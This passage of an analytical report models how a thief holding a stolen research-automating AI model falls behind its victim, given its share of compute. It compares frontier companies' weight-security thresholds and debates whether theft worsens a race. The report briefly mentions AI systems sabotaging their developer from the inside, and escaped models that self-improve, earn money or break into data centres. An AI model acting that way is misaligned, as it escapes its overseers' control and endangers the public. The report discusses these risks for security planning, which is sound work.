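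Being behind does not make acceleration more likely either. In Jones's law, easier discoveries multiply the initial pace of research, but the loop gain does not depend on the size of the gap.

Elise Brezis, Paul Krugman and Daniel Tsiddon argued in 1993 that a leading country can stick with an old technology because its long experience makes that technology more productive than a new one is at first. A poorer country with less experience and lower wages adopts the new technology, improves it and overtakes the leader. An AI company that has spent years and billions of dollars refining one architecture might likewise be slow to try another. A thief could use a stolen research-automating model to look for a better architecture, and the history of the transformer suggests that one such discovery can bring more progress than years of small improvements.

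But the thief would be no more likely to find a new architecture than any other laboratory doing as much research, except that the thief might be more willing to look. If the next architecture resembles the transformer, its advantage will also be largest in big training runs. A victim with more chips could then adopt the thief's discovery as soon as it heard about it, and would gain more than the thief.

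## The thief against a victim that keeps moving

A thief can end up well ahead of where it would have been without the theft and still fall further behind its victim every month. How far it falls behind depends mainly on how much compute it has relative to the victim. Suppose a thief takes both the weights and the training methods of a model that fully automates AI research, so the two have the same software on the day of the theft. Each then does its own research on the compute it already has. The compute share, κ, is the thief's compute as a fraction of the victim's.

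### How much longer the thief takes

Ord's version of Jones's law for full automation gives the speed at which either laboratory improves:

Improvement in A per year = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The thief has only κ times as much compute (C), so at any given A it improves at κ^λ times the speed the victim had at the same A. Each small step up therefore takes the thief κ^(−λ) times as long, and so does the whole climb:

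Thief's time to reach any level = κ^(−λ) × victim's time to reach it

The thief is slower by a factor that depends only on κ and the parallel-work exponent, λ. The difficulty exponent, β, cancels, and r cancels with it, so the factor is the same whether progress is speeding up or fading.

| Thief's compute share (κ) | Times as long if λ = 0.5 | If λ = 0.6 | If λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2 |
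| 1/5 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 5 |
| 1/10 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 10 |
| 1/16 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 16 |

The last row corresponds to IFP's estimate of the gap between the leading American and Chinese laboratories.

A low λ helps the thief, because when copies of one model mostly repeat each other's work, the victim gains little from running far more of them than the thief does.

The rule also holds if research needs experiments as well as researchers. A thief with a fifth of the chips can run a fifth as many AI researchers and has a fifth as much compute for experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, cutting both inputs to a fifth cuts research effort to a fifth, however easily one input can replace the other. But the rule overstates the thief's speed on training runs, because a run that needs a fixed amount of computation takes five times as long on a fifth of the chips, as in the λ = 1 column.

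The thief's software after t months is what the victim had after κ^λ × t months, so its delay grows steadily:

Months behind = (1 − κ^λ) × months since the theft

With a fifth of the victim's compute and λ at 0.6, the thief falls another 0.62 months behind each month. If it was eight months behind before the theft, it is eight months behind again after 13 months. With half the compute, this would take nearly two years.

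### Whether the gap settles, widens or closes

You can't tell from a delay in months how much better the victim's software is, because that also depends on how fast software is improving, which r affects. Each figure in the table is the victim's algorithmic efficiency divided by the thief's, calculated from the equation. The table assumes that ordinary progress triples A every year, that the thief has a fifth of the victim's compute, and that λ is 0.6. The victim starts at five times the ordinary pace, so the thief starts at 1.9 times.

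| Months after the theft | r = 0.6 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| 12 | 4.0 | 30 | 280 |
| 18 | 5.0 | 160 | 810,000 |
| Later | settles at 11 | keeps growing | infinite after 22 months |

In all three columns, the thief after a year has the software that the victim had after four and a half months.

If r is below 1, both laboratories slow down as research gets harder, and the victim slows down more because it is further along. The ratio of the thief's software to the victim's settles at:

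κ^(r/(1−r))

With κ at 1/5 and r at 0.6, this is one eleventh. The thief's starting point isn't in the formula because its effect fades over time. A thief that began with half the victim's efficiency would, after five years, have nearly 90% of the efficiency of one that began level with the victim. Stealing the model moves the thief along its path by a fixed number of months, and those months add less and less efficiency as progress slows.

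The formula is very sensitive to r. If the thief has a fifth of the victim's compute, the victim's software ends up five times as good as the thief's when r is 0.5, about 40 times as good when r is 0.7, and about two million times as good when r is 0.9, though that last gap would take a very long time to open.

The gap is wider if experiments contribute to research alongside AI labour. The loop gain, ρ, is then smaller than r, and the exponent in the formula becomes r/(1−ρ). If r is 1.2 and labour and experiments contribute equally, ρ is 0.6 and the exponent is 3. The thief's progress fades, and the victim's software settles at 125 times as good as the thief's.

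If r is 1 or more, the gap between thief and victim never stabilizes. Over 18 months, the thief in the last column accelerates from 1.9 to 2.8 times the ordinary pace, while the victim accelerates from five to 28 times. The thief's acceleration would look alarming to anyone who didn't see the victim's. When the victim's software reaches infinity in the equation, the thief's has improved about 120-fold.

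A small head start in software could not make up for a thief's shortage of chips. If r is 1.2, a laboratory with a fifth of its rival's compute would need software about 15,000 times as good to reach the singularity at the same time.

Software cannot improve forever, and a limit on it eventually shrinks the victim's lead. With the median values from Forethought's model and a limit ten billion times the starting level, which is within the model's range, the victim's lead over a thief with a fifth of the compute peaks at about 1,300-fold after roughly nine months. The victim then slows sharply because it is near the limit, while the thief still has easier improvements to make. The lead falls to about 50-fold after two years and eightfold after four.

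Very fast research could shorten this further. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, gives the example of a field that human researchers would exhaust in five to ten years. AI systems working 100 times as fast would exhaust it in 18 to 37 days. A thief with a fifth of the compute would take 48 to 96 days if λ were 0.6, so the victim would keep its lead for only a month or two after finishing.

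Even then, the thief would match the victim only in software. As long as the victim had five times as many chips, it could run five times as many AI researchers and train larger models.

### A leader with five times the compute

In a scenario from an online debate about AI security, a leading company or country has an AI that automates 90% of AI research. At full speed, the leader needs four months to train a much better model, and another four to train one that is more or less superintelligent, meaning far better than people at almost everything. A rival steals the AI, but it has a fifth of the leader's compute and needs 20 months for each step. Without the theft, the rival would have needed about 18 months to build a model as good as the stolen one.

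Twenty months is five times four, so the scenario implicitly sets λ at 1. That is right if each step is one enormous training run, but if each step is mostly research, the thief is faster than the scenario implies.

| | Thief's time to superintelligence after stealing the model | Without the theft |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 40 months | 58 months |
| λ = 0.6 | 21 months | 39 months |
| λ = 0.5 | 18 months | 36 months |

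The leader needs eight months in every case. The theft always saves the thief 18 months, but this is less than a third of its total time if λ is 1 and half if λ is 0.5.

Even with λ at 1, a sensible thief would probably not take 20 months over a step, because it could first use the stolen AI to improve its training methods. Suppose those methods improve at twice the ordinary pace, or ninefold a year. Seven months of research would then cut the training run from 20 months to five and a half, so the whole step would take about twelve and a half. The leader would gain nothing by delaying its own run to do research at the same pace, because that run is already so short that the research would take at least as much time as it saved.

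Neither side in the scenario knows these numbers. The leader thinks, with 80% confidence, that each of its own steps will take two to eight months, while the rival, which has less information, thinks one to 16. The rival thinks each of its own steps will take 10 to 40 months, while the leader, which knows less about the rival's steps, thinks five to 80. In both sides' estimates, the range for the rival's steps overlaps with the range for the leader's, so both think the thief could win.

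The overlap makes the thief's chances look better than they are, because both laboratories face the same step. If the step turns out to be easy, it is easy for both, and the thief still takes five times as long. A thief with a fifth of the compute can beat a leader going at full speed only if it is luckier in its research, or if compute matters less than expected.

The theft takes away most of the leader's room to slow down. Under the scenario's lower estimates, the leader has at least five months before the thief could have superintelligence, compared with 17 without the theft, but these figures count only one of the thief's two steps. Counting both gives about ten months with the theft and 22 without it. The leader needs eight, so the theft leaves it about two months to spare for testing and negotiation instead of 14. People who work on AI security disagree about whether losing that time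 makes a race more dangerous.

The thief's compute relative to the leader's also determines how much effort the leader can move elsewhere. If the thief had a fifth as much compute, the leader could devote four fifths of its own to safety work before its research slowed to the thief's pace. If the thief had half as much, the leader could spare only half.

### How a stolen model loses its value

A stolen model doesn't get worse with time, but it is useful to the thief only while the thief has nothing as good. The thief's own models or freely available ones may catch up with it.

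The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about eight index points, by Epoch AI's measure. If each point raises research effort by 9%, a figure based on reports from Anthropic's engineers, a stolen model eight points better than any open one would double the thief's research effort. If open models improve by 15 points a year, that advantage would fall to 1.4 times after three months and disappear after six and a half. With the smaller productivity gains that METR found, it would start at only about 1.4 times.

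This limits the advantage even for a criminal group that could never have built such a model. The group would keep that advantage indefinitely if its only alternative were to build a model itself, but it can download one instead.

Chinese developers supply many of these downloads. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) reports that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights and code. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Luong describes a loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which in turn attract more users. The faster this loop improves the open models, the sooner a stolen model is no better than one anyone can download.

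A successful theft might slow progress in the open models that would otherwise make the stolen one obsolete. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, expects Chinese companies to keep sharing their models openly while they are well behind, since they benefit from it and have little worth hiding. He expects them to become secretive once they have nearly caught up by stealing an American model.

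A stolen model keeps its value longest when it comes from a fast and secretive laboratory. A laboratory working at five times the ordinary pace makes 30 months of ordinary algorithmic progress in half a year. Open developers who had to rediscover its methods at the ordinary pace would need about 30 months to match a model stolen at the end of that period, but they might need only the usual few months if they could copy the methods.

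### The theft of Agent-2

*AI 2027* contains the most detailed published account of such a theft. In its scenario, the leading American and Chinese companies are the fictional OpenBrain and DeepCent. DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026. In January 2027, OpenBrain has a model, Agent-2, that triples the pace of the company's algorithmic progress. Chinese spies steal the model's weights in February, when OpenBrain has twice as much compute as DeepCent.

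DeepCent first has to get Agent-2 running on a mixture of older and lower-quality chips. It has Agent-2 work on this problem too, and within a month or so the company is using its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans use theirs. So the stolen model increases the thief's usable compute as well as helping its research.

By August, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. Its AIs multiply its pace of research by 10, compared with 25 at OpenBrain, and it still has only 10% of the world's compute to OpenBrain's 20%. The trailing American companies have almost matched OpenBrain's January model by July, so the stolen weights are worth little by then.

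Dean gives the multipliers for four dates. Each multiplier compares a company's pace with its pace without AI. The fourth column shows how many months earlier OpenBrain had reached DeepCent's multiplier, assuming steady exponential growth between Dean's dates. The last two columns show the delay from the formula, with λ at 0.6.

| Date | OpenBrain | DeepCent | DeepCent's delay in months | Formula, half the compute | Formula, a sixteenth |
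|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 8 | before the theft | before the theft |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 8.1 |

The formula and the scenario agree well for the first six months. After that, DeepCent falls more than three months behind under the formula but stays less than two months behind in Dean's figures, even though Dean estimates that American cyberattacks reduce DeepCent's multiplier by 40% in December. One possible reason for the smaller lag is that DeepCent had a spy inside OpenBrain until August, so it was not relying only on its own research.

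*AI 2027* also has DeepCent working at half OpenBrain's pace in August, "mainly due to the compute deficit". That looks high. DeepCent's 10x speedup from AI is only 40% of OpenBrain's 25x, and DeepCent would be slower even without AI because it has fewer chips. The formula puts its pace at about 30% of OpenBrain's.

DeepCent's share of compute may be the least realistic part of the scenario. It gets to half of OpenBrain's compute because the Chinese government merges its AI companies and gives them almost all of the country's AI chips. If China's leading laboratories had a sixteenth of the compute, as IFP estimates, a thief would be nearly five months behind by August and eight by December, which is as far behind as DeepCent was before the theft. The scenario's dates are also very uncertain. AI 2027 says that progress through 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster.

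After the theft, DeepCent is never more than about two and a half months behind OpenBrain, but OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 1.25 times DeepCent's in April to five times in December. Ord warns that, in general, a stronger feedback loop widens the capability gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. At the ordinary pace of progress, a four-month lead makes the leader's methods 1.4 times as efficient as the rival's. At five times that pace, the same lead makes them six times as efficient, and at 25 times, more than 9,000 times, unless software reaches its limits first.

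A theft erases the thief's delay but does not stop the thief from falling behind again. Each month it then loses matters more than any month by which it trailed before the theft.

### Stealing again

A thief that can steal repeatedly can limit how far it falls behind. With a fifth of the compute and λ at 0.6, a thief that steals once is seven months behind after one year and 15 months behind after two. If it stole the victim's latest software every six months, it would never be more than four months behind. Its long-run rate of progress would equal the victim's for as long as the thefts continued, however few chips it had.

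A thief that expects only one chance should wait, if it can be sure of succeeding later. In *AI 2027*, Chinese intelligence has to choose between stealing Agent-1 in 2026 and waiting for a better model. By the formula, a thief with half the victim's compute that steals now will, a year from now, have the software the victim had after eight months. If it waits six months to steal, it will have, at the end of the same year, the software the victim had after ten months. But the victim may improve its security in the meantime, and then the thief gets nothing.

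Repeated theft also gets harder as the victim speeds up. Suppose the thief has a fifth of the victim's compute and wants to keep the victim's methods from becoming more than ten times as efficient as its own. The table shows how often it would have to steal if each copy arrived immediately.

| Victim's pace of research (1 = ordinary) | Longest delay the thief can allow | Time between thefts |
|---|---|---|
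| 1 | 25 months | 41 months |
| 5 | 5 months | 8 months |
| 25 | 1 month | 7 weeks |
| 50 | 2 weeks | 3 to 4 weeks |

At the ordinary pace, a single theft is enough for more than three years. At 50 times the pace, which OpenBrain reaches in September 2027, the thief would need spies or hackers inside the company almost permanently.

Slow copying becomes a serious problem for the thief at these speeds. After the theft of Agent-2, OpenBrain closes many of the fast internet connections out of its data centres, and *AI 2027* estimates that stealing another model the same way would take more than three months. A model that took three months to copy would be behind by a factor of 1.3 in algorithmic efficiency at the ordinary pace of research, but by a factor of nearly 1,000 if the victim's research ran at 25 times that pace.

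Training methods take up much less space than weights, and some can be explained in a conversation. In August 2027, DeepCent's last spy can still send home the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4, though the weights have been out of reach for months. DeepCent then has to train its own versions. If a training run takes OpenBrain three months, it takes DeepCent six with half the compute, so DeepCent would get each new model three months late even if it learned every method on the day it was discovered. With a sixteenth of the compute, the same run would take four years.

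## Whether research-automating models should set the line for weight security

Strong security is expensive and slows a company's own researchers, so no company guards every model against every thief. The leading AI companies promise or recommend stronger security for a model's weights once the model gains a dangerous ability, so they have to decide which ability calls for the strongest protection. Automating AI research is an obvious candidate if stealing such a model would keep accelerating the thief's research, and a weaker one if the boost would fade.

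### How strong protection can be

Companies often describe weight security with a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues. Security level 1 (SL1) would probably stop amateurs, and SL2 would stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. SL3 adds protection against criminal syndicates and malicious insiders. SL4 should withstand standard operations by the states with the best hackers, which RAND defines as having about a hundred specialists, a year and up to $10 million. SL5 should withstand even those states' top-priority operations, which RAND defines as having about a thousand people, several years and up to $1 billion.

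A research-automating model would probably attract the more expensive kind of theft operation. Banerjee thought a state might pay $100 million for a leading model, which is ten times the budget of the operations that SL4 has to withstand.

A reader of *The Checklist*, an essay on what AI companies must do to succeed at AI safety, raised the same problem. The essay called for protection against all but the most sophisticated state attacks when transformative AI first arrives, and predicted that the weights of such models would be among the most sought-after resources in history. The reader objected that SL4 would stop routine attacks by states but not the top-priority attacks that these weights would draw.

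However, SL5 may not be available in time. Anthropic's February 2026 post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* cites RAND's judgement that this level of protection is "currently not possible".

### How three companies define the line

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the most recent of the three companies' policies, and its version 3.4 took effect in July. Its threshold for automated AI research is met if either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause of much of the doubling. The pace must double compared with both what Anthropic would expect and the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI.

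The doubling refers to the pace of progress, not to research effort. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, the total gain is ninefold, and at double the pace it would be 81-fold. Making every researcher twice as productive would not necessarily achieve that.

Once a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that stealing the weights would not make even a team backed by a top-tier state significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require roughly SL4, adjusted for the strongest plausible thief not bound by a credible safety regime. Companies inside such a regime would not have to treat each other as potential thieves. The recommendations also cover insiders, including the chief executive.

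Anthropic addresses this advice to the whole industry and does not promise to follow it alone. It argues that if careful companies paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In its own plan, Anthropic promises to research unconventional ways of stopping the best-resourced attackers, and to keep complete records of its AI development, which AI systems would search for signs of theft and sabotage. The review *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the commitments do not match the risks of automated research.

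OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework serve the same purpose. The table uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework and the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and the other two companies may have revised theirs since the versions in the table.

| Company | When AI research counts as automated | Weight security at that point | Weight security for weapons and cyberattacks |
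|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Models could replace all research staff, or AI doubles the pace of progress | About SL4, as a recommendation to the industry | About SL4 for new biological or chemical weapons, protection against opportunistic theft for known ones, no threshold for cyberattacks |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | "High": AI gives every researcher the equivalent of a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical": AI research is fully automated | "High": OpenAI's own standard of the same name. "Critical": no further development until OpenAI has defined a sufficient standard | The same two standards |
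| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | AI substantially speeds up progress, for example by doubling it, or could fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI | SL3 for the speed-up, SL4 for full automation | SL2 |

Google DeepMind comes closest to making research automation the critical line, because it recommends security two levels higher for research automation than for weapons or cyberattacks. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) quotes its reason, that misuse of research-automating models could lead to the "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models". Anthropic recommends SL4 for new biological weapons as well as for research automation, and OpenAI's 2025 text treats the dangers alike.

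All three companies define the line by what happens in their own research, but the harm from a theft depends on how the model affects the thief's research. In July 2026, Anthropic decided that its threshold would not be met if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if AI was making it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. If a company stopped getting new chips and help from AI only made up for the loss, the company would not meet the doubling condition. But a thief whose chip supply was still growing would get the same help with no loss to offset. For weight security, the better measure is how much faster research goes with the model than without it.

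That measure is also hard to obtain. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that ruling out that a model had reached even its older, lower threshold was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. ETO's archived copy of the older policy, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, defines that threshold as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher or dramatically speed up the growth of AI.

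According to the change log in Anthropic's policy, the company decided in May 2025 that the threats at its entry-level threshold, one of two it had made by splitting an older one, came mostly from AI systems sabotaging the company from the inside rather than from theft. It therefore removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 standard, the protection it then used for its strongest models, had to stop. Version 3 of the policy puts protection against theft by state-backed teams at the top of its recommendations for automated research, and also recommends that developers guard against insiders with the highest access. The two positions are compatible, since a model that replaces a junior researcher is worth much less to a thief than one that replaces the whole staff.

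### Whether the protection is ready

Anthropic told the US securities regulator in November 2026 that it had met the doubling condition, so by its own recommendation it should already have security of roughly SL4. But in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, Anthropic aims to complete a strong majority of its main security improvements by 1 July 2027, almost eight months after that announcement. At twice the ordinary pace, its researchers would make about 15 months of ordinary progress in that time. The goal doesn't refer to a RAND level.

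The roadmap also shows how hard the strongest protection is to achieve. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks, which have no outside connection, were feasible within one or two years, when powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to find out how much that security would reduce productivity. It had not put the same effort into physical security. It planned to move systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring such isolation for some uses of research-automating systems, to protect the weights and sensitive research results.

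### The case for making research automation the critical line

A thief who steals a model that can help design a virus gets only that help unless someone improves the model. A stolen model that can do AI research may improve itself. Clymer and colleagues argue that this makes theft more serious because systems can become more capable after they leak. A thief could also build more powerful AI without first assembling a talented research staff.

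Their paper came out of a two-day workshop of 20 experts from academia, industry, government and civil society. The participants agreed that by the time AI agents cross a certain threshold, developers should be able to stop well-resourced attackers, insiders and the developers' own AI systems from taking critical software. Agents cross the threshold if they can improve quickly, for example within a year, to the point where they could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They must be able to do so with little compute and no more help than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills could give.

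The definition of "little compute" is puzzling because its limit, 100 times what leading developers use for training, would exclude almost nobody. If the intended limit was a hundredth of what they use, the threshold is very demanding. By the previous section's formula, with the parallel-work exponent, λ, at 0.6, a thief with a hundredth of the victim's chips takes about 16 times as long as the victim to reach any level of ability. The thief could reach catastrophic abilities within a year only if the victim could reach them in about three weeks. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that AI may never cross the threshold, because rapid improvement through software alone may not happen.

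A theft of model weights can't be undone, but for most models it matters less as open models catch up. If the thief's loop gain is above 1, though, a stolen research-automating model leads to better models that keep their value after it becomes obsolete, and tightening security after the theft comes too late to prevent this.

Outsiders might not notice the growth either. Clymer and colleagues warn that escaped systems could become extremely dangerous only after months or years of improving themselves. When they wrote in 2025, the British and American government institutes tested models only before public release and could not track those that companies used internally. A thief would reveal less than a company does. Banerjee notes that a developer could, for instance, train its model in advance to react to a secret passphrase, then use the phrase to recognise a stolen copy if the thief offered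 it to the public. But the developer could not test a copy that a state kept for its own research.

Another argument is that research automation brings the other dangers closer. Anthropic warns that it could speed up AI progress so much that all the other threats in its policy develop very quickly. A company that based its security on a model's current skill in biology might protect it too little, because a thief could use it to build one far better at biology. This argument requires a large speed-up, but the speed-up can be brief, and the loop gain doesn't have to be above 1.

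Security also takes a long time to build. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most of the safety practices they discuss need more than two years of preparation. If a company waits for proof that a loop is accelerating, it will start the work at least two years late.

### The case against

Models can become dangerous in other ways before they automate research. In February 2026, Anthropic described its best models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. At the time, it thought full automation of research was plausible as soon as early 2027. A company that reserved strong security for models that automate research would have left weights that could help people make these weapons poorly guarded for at least nine months.

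One participant in an online debate about AI security pointed out that a thief needs very little inference to extract a weapons recipe, and no longer needs the model afterwards. Defences may also lag behind biological threats for longer than behind others. Chan and colleagues explain that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make and administer every vaccine dose.

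But theft may not be the main route to such weapons. Anthropic reasoned in 2025 that the danger from people with basic training comes from large numbers of them having an unguarded model. Theft is less likely to cause that than a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards on any topic. This reasoning fails if somebody publishes the stolen weights, as one of Banerjee's activists might. It also doesn't apply to new weapons, because a single well-funded team with stolen weights could be enough to make them. Anthropic recommends SL4 for those too. If models learn to design new weapons before they automate research, SL4 will already be due, and research automation could only justify going beyond it.

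Most thieves also lack the chips to gain much from a research-automating model, since a thief with a small share of compute quickly falls behind. The participant who doubted the danger from small thieves estimated that using a stolen model for anything dangerous would take hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of compute, which is hard to spend in secret. The weapons recipe is a counterexample, but the argument holds for research. It doesn't apply to a state that already owns large data centres, because the state could run the stolen model there without buying anything new.

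A security standard for weights may also protect the wrong thing. In the earlier examples, a thief who could train its own models gained more from stealing the training methods than from stealing the weights, and the methods are easier to steal. Anthropic's recommendation for automated research covers only stolen or modified weights. Clymer and colleagues ask developers to protect "critical AI software", which can include the methods, so their recommendation fits the threat better.

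The last objection is that good models are free to download. If open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, a thief gains almost nothing by stealing a model that has been on sale for half a year. This is a good reason to guard old models less strictly than new ones. The objection is much weaker for models that a company uses only internally, and Chan and colleagues note that these are the first to do research. They need protection from the company's first use or earlier, since a thief could take a model as soon as training ends. Mathur reports that Amodei's proposals for legislation would let regulators block training and internal use as well as commercial release.

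### Whether theft makes a race worse

All these arguments assume that the victim and the world are better off if the theft fails. Another participant in the online debate, who also raised the doubt about small thieves, thought the opposite might be true for major powers. A country that suspects its rival has a decisive model but cannot check may race harder than one that can. The participant guessed that the best stable arrangement would give major nations access to each other's competing models.

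The participant drew a comparison with nuclear weapons. If two equally strong countries each see a 30% chance that the other is far ahead, and being far behind would be a disaster, each builds more weapons to be safe. Each then responds to the other's buildup, and neither can stop. If each could count the other's warheads, both could settle for fewer. The participant added that a company has less reason to rush if its rivals can copy the result almost at once. The participant also thought security against states was unlikely to work anyway, because thousands of people need access to a model and the systems that run it are connected to the internet.

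A critic proposed letting rivals query each other's models over the internet without handing over the weights. The first participant answered that a rival could not tell whether it was querying the best model or a deliberately weakened one, though workable verification would provide much of the benefit. The critic thought that enough effort could produce adequate checks, and that spies might provide them anyway.

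The critic then raised three objections to the comparison. First, a country gains a capability by stealing a model, but not by counting a rival's warheads. Second, a research-automating model helps to build its successor, while warheads do little to help build more warheads. Third, a country with several thousand warheads gains almost nothing from more, but a country that stole a powerful model and chose not to develop it further might lose to one that did. The first participant called the second objection an important argument against letting such models spread, and said it was very scary that more of the world's resources could then go into AI research with the best system.

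A third participant thought governments would eventually impose extreme security anyway, so the question was when. In this participant's example, a company with weak security builds a model that speeds up AI research tenfold, and China steals it immediately. The American government then secures the company, but China's research is now much faster, so to stay ahead, the United States races towards AI far smarter than people. If the security had been ready earlier, the United States would have had a larger lead and a stronger position in negotiations.

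The example leaves out how much compute China has. Suppose China starts eight months behind the company with a fifth of its compute, the theft includes the training methods, and λ is 0.6. China's research would then run at about 3.8 times the ordinary pace, against 10 times for the company. After six months at those speeds, the company would be 37 months of ordinary progress ahead, compared with 62 months without the theft. Its lead would be smaller but still growing, and it would not need to race.

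Whether a government raced anyway would depend on what it knew. If it saw only the theft, it might assume that its rival had caught up, but if it also knew how many chips the rival had, it would see that this wasn't so. The first participant also suspected that compute would matter more than algorithms and weights. If so, the two sides could calm a race by counting each other's chips. Neither side would have to hand over any chips, and knowing the number wouldn't help the other side's research. Counting would bring the main benefit of shared access without spreading the model.

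Theft also undermines voluntary restraint. Anthropic promises that if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If a well-equipped competitor stole the model, the lead would shrink, and the promise might no longer apply.

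Waiting periods have a similar weakness. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Suppose a state with a fifth of the company's compute stole such a model on the first day of a 90-day wait and began using it for research immediately. By the end of the wait, the state would have done as much research with it as the company could have done in 34 days, while the company would have used it only for safety work. With a 14-day wait, the state would have done about five days' worth. So the longer a company waits, the more important it is to secure the model.

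The spread of powerful models may have benefits that the race argument doesn't cover. Chan and colleagues say it could help to preserve checks on power within and between states, because a single actor could turn a large lead into dominance. They also warn that the prospect of such dominance could lead rivals to strike first. Clymer and colleagues see the same benefits, but prefer caution until somebody has shown that society can withstand catastrophic attacks. Theft is a poor way to spread models to balance power, because it gives the model to whoever has the best spies, and the victim may not know that power is now balanced.

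### Which thief should set the level

The right level of protection depends on who might steal the model and what happens to it afterwards. The table applies the previous section's formula, again with λ at 0.6, to three thieves who have both the weights and the methods. The compute shares are illustrative. The second column shows how much of the victim's progress the thief's AI researchers would repeat in their first year. The last two columns give this report's judgement of which danger should set the level of protection.

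| Thief and its share of the victim's compute | Victim's progress repeated in a year | If the loop gain is below 1 | If the loop gain is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with large compute (1/5) | 4.6 months | Research automation, at least SL4. The boost fades, but the victim loses its lead for about a year | Research automation, SL5. The thief's research keeps accelerating after the victim finds out |
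| State with little compute (1/100) | 23 days | Weapons and cyberattacks, SL4. These need few chips, and the state may have excellent hackers | Weapons and cyberattacks, SL4, unless the state can obtain many more chips or pass the model to a state that has them. Then research automation, SL5 |
| Small group (1/10,000) | A day and a half | Weapons and cyberattacks, SL3 | Weapons and cyberattacks, SL3, unless the group can gain compute quickly. Then research automation, SL4 or higher |

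Research automation sets the security level needed against a state with large compute, whether the loop gain is above or below the threshold. A higher gain strengthens the case for SL5, but even a fading boost is very valuable to a state that can run many AI researchers. For thieves with less compute, the loop gain alone makes little difference. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months of full automation if the returns to research effort stayed at Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 and nothing else got in the way. A thief would need about four years with a fifth of the compute, about 24 years with a hundredth, and almost 400 years with a ten-thousandth.

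These times assume that the thief never gets more chips. A state with a hundredth of the victim's compute that raised its share to a fifth would move into the top row. An escaped model that could earn money or break into data centres might do the same, and the comparison with time bombs rests on this case. A small group could also sell the stolen model, so a company has to plan for the strongest actor that could plausibly steal or buy it.

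No company knows whether its loop gain is above or below 1. The earlier calibration from Anthropic's data put the loop gain at about 0.6, with a range that reached past 1, and Chan and colleagues think gains from newer systems are probably approaching that threshold. A thief doesn't know either. How much a state spends on stealing a model depends on what it hopes the model will do, so a company with a loop gain of 0.6 may face the same attack as one with a loop gain of 1.2.

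A model's ability to help with weapons and cyberattacks should therefore determine when strong protection starts, because that ability arrives before research automation and almost any thief can use it. Research automation should determine how strong the protection must eventually be, because it gives the best-resourced states a reason to mount their most expensive operations. A company that considered only research automation would protect its models too late, while one that considered only weapons and cyberattacks might stop at SL4 even though its model was worth a top-priority attack.

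Going beyond SL4 is worthwhile only if the extra security prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose that isolated networks slow a company's research by 10%. At the ordinary pace, the company would lose 1.2 months of progress a year. If a rival eight months behind stole the company's best model and methods, the company would lose its eight-month lead. Judged by the lead alone, the networks are worth having if they cut the yearly chance of such a theft by more than 15 percentage points. If AI had doubled the company's pace, the slowdown would lose it 2.4 months of ordinary progress a year, and the required cut would be up to 30 points. It could be smaller because the stolen model would also speed up the rival's research, making the theft more harmful. Anthropic's roadmap describes tests of how much such networks reduce productivity but gives no figure.
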